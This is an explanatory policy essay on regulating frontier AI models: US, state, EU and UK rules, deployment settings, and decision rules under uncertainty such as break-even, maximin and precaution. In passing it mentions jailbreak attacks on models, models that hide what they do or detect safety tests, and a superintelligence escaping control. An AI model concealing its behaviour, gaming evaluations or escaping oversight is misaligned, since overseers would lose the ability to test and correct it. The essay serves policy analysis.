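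### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would give the government a formal power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it is released, and tell the government about serious incidents.
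- Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they did.
- The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, must also hire a verifier licensed by the government, who can see unredacted records at any time.

The verifier has to judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Few AI rules include any risk acceptance criterion.

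The bill's test is much more lenient than the British criteria for industrial plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills thousands of people and does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes easily. Yet its risk is 50 times HSE's proposed ceiling of 1 in 5,000 for major industrial accidents. The bill's test would also let a developer stop reducing the risk once the benefits outweighed it, which Britain's ALARP test does not allow.

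A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's release, development or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.

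These rules would have improved the handling of Fable 5. Anthropic would have received written reasons and, unless the danger was too urgent, a chance to fix the fault first. The secretary would have had to find a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and that finding looks difficult to make on the evidence Anthropic describes. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though a future administration might still argue that an export control has a different purpose.

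However, the bill leaves the burden of proof with the government. A developer can still sell a model that nobody can show is safe, unless the government can show that disaster is imminent.

### What the states require

The bill would also override much of what three states have enacted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical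 harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An audit can usefully show that a company kept its promises, but the company decides what to promise. If Anthropic released a model whose risk it had judged too high, an auditor could still find that the company had fully followed its own policy.

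### Europe's rules

The European Union comes closest to asking for a safety case. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out a way to comply. A developer that signs the code must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead only if the model meets them. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had asked for something very similar.

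The code also usually calls for outside evaluators unless, for example, the developer can't find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

The AI Office does not have to accept the report before the model goes on sale. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A European official who found a developer's argument unconvincing could act on it, but probably after Europeans had started using the model.

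| Regime | Publication | Outside audit | Proof of safety before release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No | No, only voluntary government tests | No | Nobody, under the order itself |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Framework and model reports | Yearly for large developers, plus a verifier for the largest | No | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
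| California SB 53 | Framework and model reports | No | No | No regulator |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework | No | No | No regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework | Yearly from 2028 | No | No regulator |
| EU AI Act and code | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Usually, under the code | Written justification, but no approval | European Commission |

### Britain's gaps

Britain has one of the best public teams for testing frontier models, but no law lets it act on the results. *Guardrails for growth*, published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's protection. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model, and the government has no power to restrict or halt a release. Nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable.

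These gaps need filling together. A developer can't prove that its model is safe enough until somebody decides how safe it must be. If ministers had the power to halt releases but developers had no duty to supply evidence, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Companies don't have to give it access to a new model, or act when its assessment differs from theirs. For example, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test, but it had no legal power to insist on a longer test before the launch.

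The committee recommended new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases such as publishing a model's weights. It acknowledged that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. A British power to halt deployment could keep a model off the market in Britain but could not stop a company in California from training one.

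The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, responded in part on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked about AI at a hearing in Parliament. Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The verifiers might work inside the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents his answer as a call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

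Byrne welcomed the principles as close to the committee's own, but asked whether developers would accept them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people at the leading companies, worried by the pace of progress, had asked for intervention.

Independent verification would fill one of the committee's ten gaps. The principle of control includes being able to intervene when AI goes wrong, but it doesn't specify who would intervene or under what law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. The government normally has two months to reply formally to a committee report, so its reply would be due by mid-January 2027.

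## Which of these responses can work for frontier models?

A government that gained the power to stop a frontier model would still have to decide when to use it, and what to accept instead. In other industries, each of the possible responses worked only under certain conditions:

- Limits on use need a boundary that somebody can check without trusting the system, such as the motorways in the UN's lane-keeping rules.
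- A backup has to fail for different reasons than the main system, like the hardwired protection at Sizewell B.
- A staged release needs harm that people can see early and a decision that they can reverse, as California did with Cruise.
- Evidence stays relevant only while the version stays the same, which is the reason for locking medical algorithms.
- Refusals and exemptions need an authority that is able and willing to say no, which the FAA was not with SpaceShipTwo.

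How many of these conditions a frontier model meets depends mostly on who runs it.

| Condition | Internal use | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use has a checkable boundary | Partly, through control of computers and networks | Partly, through vetting of customers | No |
| Independent fallback | Usually, by pausing the work | Declining to answer, if something detects the danger | No |
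| Harm visible and reversible | Visible mainly to the company | Partly, since the company can shut off access | Not reversible |
| Same version | Often not, because training continues | Yes, for months at a time | No, because anyone can retrain a copy |
| Authority able to refuse | Usually only the company | Some governments, usually after release | Only before publication |

### Inside the company

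A developer has the most control over a model when only its own staff use it. The developer chooses which computers the model runs on, what data it sees and whether it can reach the internet. Conventional software can block outside connections, so this limit doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The developer can usually stop the model safely too, since pausing a training run harms nobody.

But developers want their models to write code and run experiments, which requires access to some of the systems that the limits protect. The model also changes as training continues, so earlier test results may not apply to the current version. Giving the model to a few employees first can reveal frequent mistakes but is a poor way to catch a model that hides what it is doing.

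Refusal and exemption are rarely available for frontier models, because developers seldom need outside permission to deploy them. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that even companies' own procedures for approving internal use may be largely missing. Requiring developers to notify a regulator before using the most capable models internally would be a modest start, since a regulator can't refuse a deployment it doesn't know about.

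### As a hosted service

A hosted service exposes the model to outside users, but the developer keeps the weights and can leave one version unchanged for months. The developer can restrict who uses the model more reliably than what they ask it. A company can check with ordinary paperwork that a customer is a bank or a hospital, but it needs another neural network to read millions of requests and pick out the dangerous ones. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. Classifiers can make successful attacks rarer, but on this evidence a developer can't credibly claim that attacks almost never succeed.

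Declining to answer is a good fallback for a single request, but it works less well as customers build the model into work that can't easily stop, such as defending a hospital's computers.

Staged release can work for harms such as bad advice, outages and ordinary fraud, but not for a pathogen that one user could make. A regulator could also grant an exemption on terms like Zoox's, but if it capped the number of users, one of them could still make a pathogen. Refusal remains possible even after release, because the developer can turn the service off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

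### With published weights

Because nobody can recall or control published weights, refusal works only before publication, and all the evidence has to exist by then.

Safety engineers prefer an inherently safe design to guards, and guards to warnings, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, inherently safe design is the only one of these options left. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that filtering the training data can robustly keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects. By contrast, attackers can easily restore abilities that a developer tried to remove after training.

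A developer could still host the model for some months before releasing its weights. It would learn how ordinary customers use the model, but not what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it. To learn that, the developer has to retrain a copy for harmful purposes itself, under tight security, and measure how dangerous it becomes. If the copy is too dangerous, the developer can keep hosting the model and not release the weights.

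In all three settings, these measures can make a catastrophe less likely, but they don't establish how likely it still is, so somebody has to decide without a risk estimate that everyone accepts.

### A $10 billion release

Suppose that releasing a model would bring $10 billion of benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The benefits equal the expected loss if the chance of disaster is 1%. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, recommends this kind of break-even analysis in *‘We simply do not know’* for cases where officials know the range of possibilities but can't assign probabilities within it. If every expert put the chance of disaster between 0.001% and 0.5%, the benefits would outweigh the expected loss whichever expert was right.

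Now suppose the estimates run from 0.001% to 5%. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $50 billion. The break-even point lies inside that range, so the evidence doesn't show whether the expected loss is above or below it.

Experience won't settle it soon either. Ruling out a 1% risk of disaster per release with 95% confidence would take about 299 independent releases without a disaster, by the testing formula used earlier. At ten releases a year, that would take about 30 years, and the later models would have little in common with the early ones. If the risk were 1%, those 299 releases would also have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster.

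**Expected value.** To calculate an expected loss, the decision-maker has to combine the experts' estimates. The ordinary average of the two extremes is 2.5%, which gives an expected loss of $25 billion and a clear case against release. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 0.07%. That gives an expected loss of about $0.7 billion, so the developer should go ahead. If the decision-maker thinks one of the two extremes must be right, release is worthwhile as long as the pessimist has less than about a one-in-five chance of being right. The calculation helps people see what they disagree about, but they still have to decide how far to trust the pessimist.

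Under the **worst-case rule**, or maximin, the decision-maker compares only the worst outcome of each option. Refusal costs $10 billion in lost benefits and release could cost $1 trillion, so the rule favours refusal. It would still favour refusal if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, or if the lost benefits were $900 billion, and few people would accept those results.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for situations where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes that people can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In the example, the public might well give up $10 billion to avoid a possible loss a hundred times larger. The developer's shareholders could see it differently, because they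 would get much of the gain and could lose no more than their investment.

**Waiting for evidence** makes sense if what the developer learns could change the decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model carries the 5% risk and an 80% chance that it carries the 0.001% risk. Releasing now then has an expected value of almost exactly zero, the same as refusing. A study that costs $1 billion, including the benefits lost to delay, would reveal which risk the model carries. There is an 80% chance that the developer would then release the model and gain nearly $10 billion. Otherwise it would not release it. The study is therefore worth about $7 billion after its cost.

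Even a study that missed half of the dangerous models would be worth about $3 billion. But if a dangerous model always passed, perhaps because it could detect the test, the developer would spend $1 billion and learn nothing. The case for waiting therefore depends on a test that a dangerous model would probably fail.

### Putting a number on it anyway

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that the experts' range is less of an obstacle, because officials have to make decisions and any decision implies a judgment about probabilities. A pedestrian who crosses the road has in effect judged the danger small enough. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases the model in the example, and cares about the public's losses as much as its gains, is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1%.

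*'We simply do not know'* borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's reply that you could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody should act on the number. This is a fair warning against treating a guess as a measurement, but a developer can still usefully publish its guess, because that gives other people something to challenge. Phillips-Robins also wants officials to give written reasons alongside the calculation, because the result can depend heavily on a tiny and uncertain probability of an enormous loss.

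The $1 trillion figure is no more reliable than the probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that an expert's estimate covers only the disasters the expert has thought of, and there may be relevant events that no one has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues raise the same problem with safety cases, which can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

### The precautionary principle

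Many environmental treaties deal with such doubts through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. A 1990 United Nations declaration contains a weak version, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, contains a strong version that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A regulator that requires a safety case before release puts a similar burden on the developer.

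Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version but calls the strong one "literally paralyzing". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and worry more about dangers that come easily to mind. A regulator that holds back a model capable of finding software flaws should also count the attacks the model would have helped prevent.

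This is a good argument against taking precautions against everything. It is weaker against a rule that requires proof before one particular kind of release, because such a rule does determine what to do. The question is then whether the rule does more good than harm.

Defenders of precaution can also reply that some mistakes are harder to correct than others. A developer that wrongly holds back a model's weights can publish them later, but it can't take back weights it has already published. Barrett and colleagues draw a similar contrast for a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly continued, the result could be human extinction, whereas if they wrongly halted, they would lose the benefits of frontier AI and might fall behind countries that ignored the treaty.

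Delay can also do permanent harm. Patients may die waiting for a treatment, and a country may never recover a lost military lead. But unlike extinction, these losses would leave most people alive to change the policy.

Sunstein has since become more open to precaution. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the worst-case rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but thinks it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and names AI as one possible case. He also warns that a society that tried to eliminate every uncertain catastrophe could run out of money to prevent likelier harms, and that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, once favourite examples for precaution, now look badly out of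 date in that role.

### Prohibition until safety is shown

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute now counts about 134,000 signatures.

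The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone can want regulation and still want to reach superintelligence first.

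In the debate transcribed in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark defended the statement. He wants AI companies to face the same burden of proof as companies that make drugs or aircraft. He argued that a law need not define superintelligence, and that it could list the harms society won't accept and require each company to persuade independent experts that its system is unlikely enough to cause them. His example was thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, though he wrongly placed the disaster in the United States. The true history supports his argument better. The FDA had withheld approval because it wanted better evidence of safety, and most of the victims were born in other countries.

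The size of the possible loss is the other main argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. These are opinions, and they could be badly wrong. But even if the true figure were 100 times lower, there would be a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths. Under HSE's proposed ceiling, an industrial site could have that same chance, over five years, of an accident that kills 50 people.

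The statement bans development as well as release, which is consistent with this argument. A superintelligence could escape human control while still inside the company, before any customer had used it.

Enforcing a ban would affect much more than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict some research, since better algorithms could make smaller training runs dangerous.

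The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would require a report. It is about a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used to train R1, whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. That precaution is reasonable, but such a low limit is hard to reconcile with the claim by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

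Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also say that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Release with safeguards

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against Tegmark. He expects that by about 2030 AI will largely solve mathematics and speed up science without posing the dangers Tegmark fears, and he thinks a law that defined superintelligence would probably ban such AI. He also pointed out that researchers have to build at least large parts of such a system to find out whether it is safe. If only an approved group could do that, it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

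Ball doubts that a licensing body would work much better. Aviation regulators ask for positive statements about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, but nobody knows what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. The same problem keeps developers from writing a safety case, but Ball treats it as a reason not to require one. He also expects industries threatened by AI to use a licensing body to block competition.

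He would let companies release new technology unless they behave recklessly, and make them pay for the harm they cause. But he concedes, in Shapira's transcript, that this fails for the largest disasters, such as a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage, because no developer could pay. For those risks, he prefers narrower precautions outside the model, aimed at cyberattacks and biological weapons.

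Zvi answers some of these objections in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He signed the statement as a declaration of principle, and cites Tegmark's point that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He also doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That demand is more practical, but it requires someone to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

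In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the boldest argument that delay causes deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If it kills everyone with probability x, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

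That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Anyone who cares about later generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

The formula compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, but a government could also wait. In Bostrom's model, about one person in 40 dies each year before superintelligence arrives. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to below about 18%. In his own calculations, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. In many cases, he thinks developers should move quickly until they have a capable system, then pause briefly before using it fully.

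His argument also gives little support to rushing out an ordinary frontier model. If a developer delays a chatbot by three months to test it, patients lose whatever help it would have given them in that time, which would not include a cure for ageing.

The security argument is harder to dismiss for ordinary models, because a few months can matter to people defending computer systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But a rival's progress is mainly a reason to keep developing models and give defenders early access. It is a much weaker reason to offer a model to everyone, and an even weaker reason to publish its weights, since the rival would get them too.

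Developers of frontier models therefore usually have options between prohibition and full release. A developer can test a model inside the company, then offer it to vetted customers, then to the public, and publish the weights last or never. Each step is harder to undo than the one before, so each should require stronger evidence. This order fails if the model could cause a catastrophe during internal testing, in which case the signatories are right that the proof has to come before development.

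The order also fails if nobody acts on the evidence. Bostrom argues that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans because of the results.
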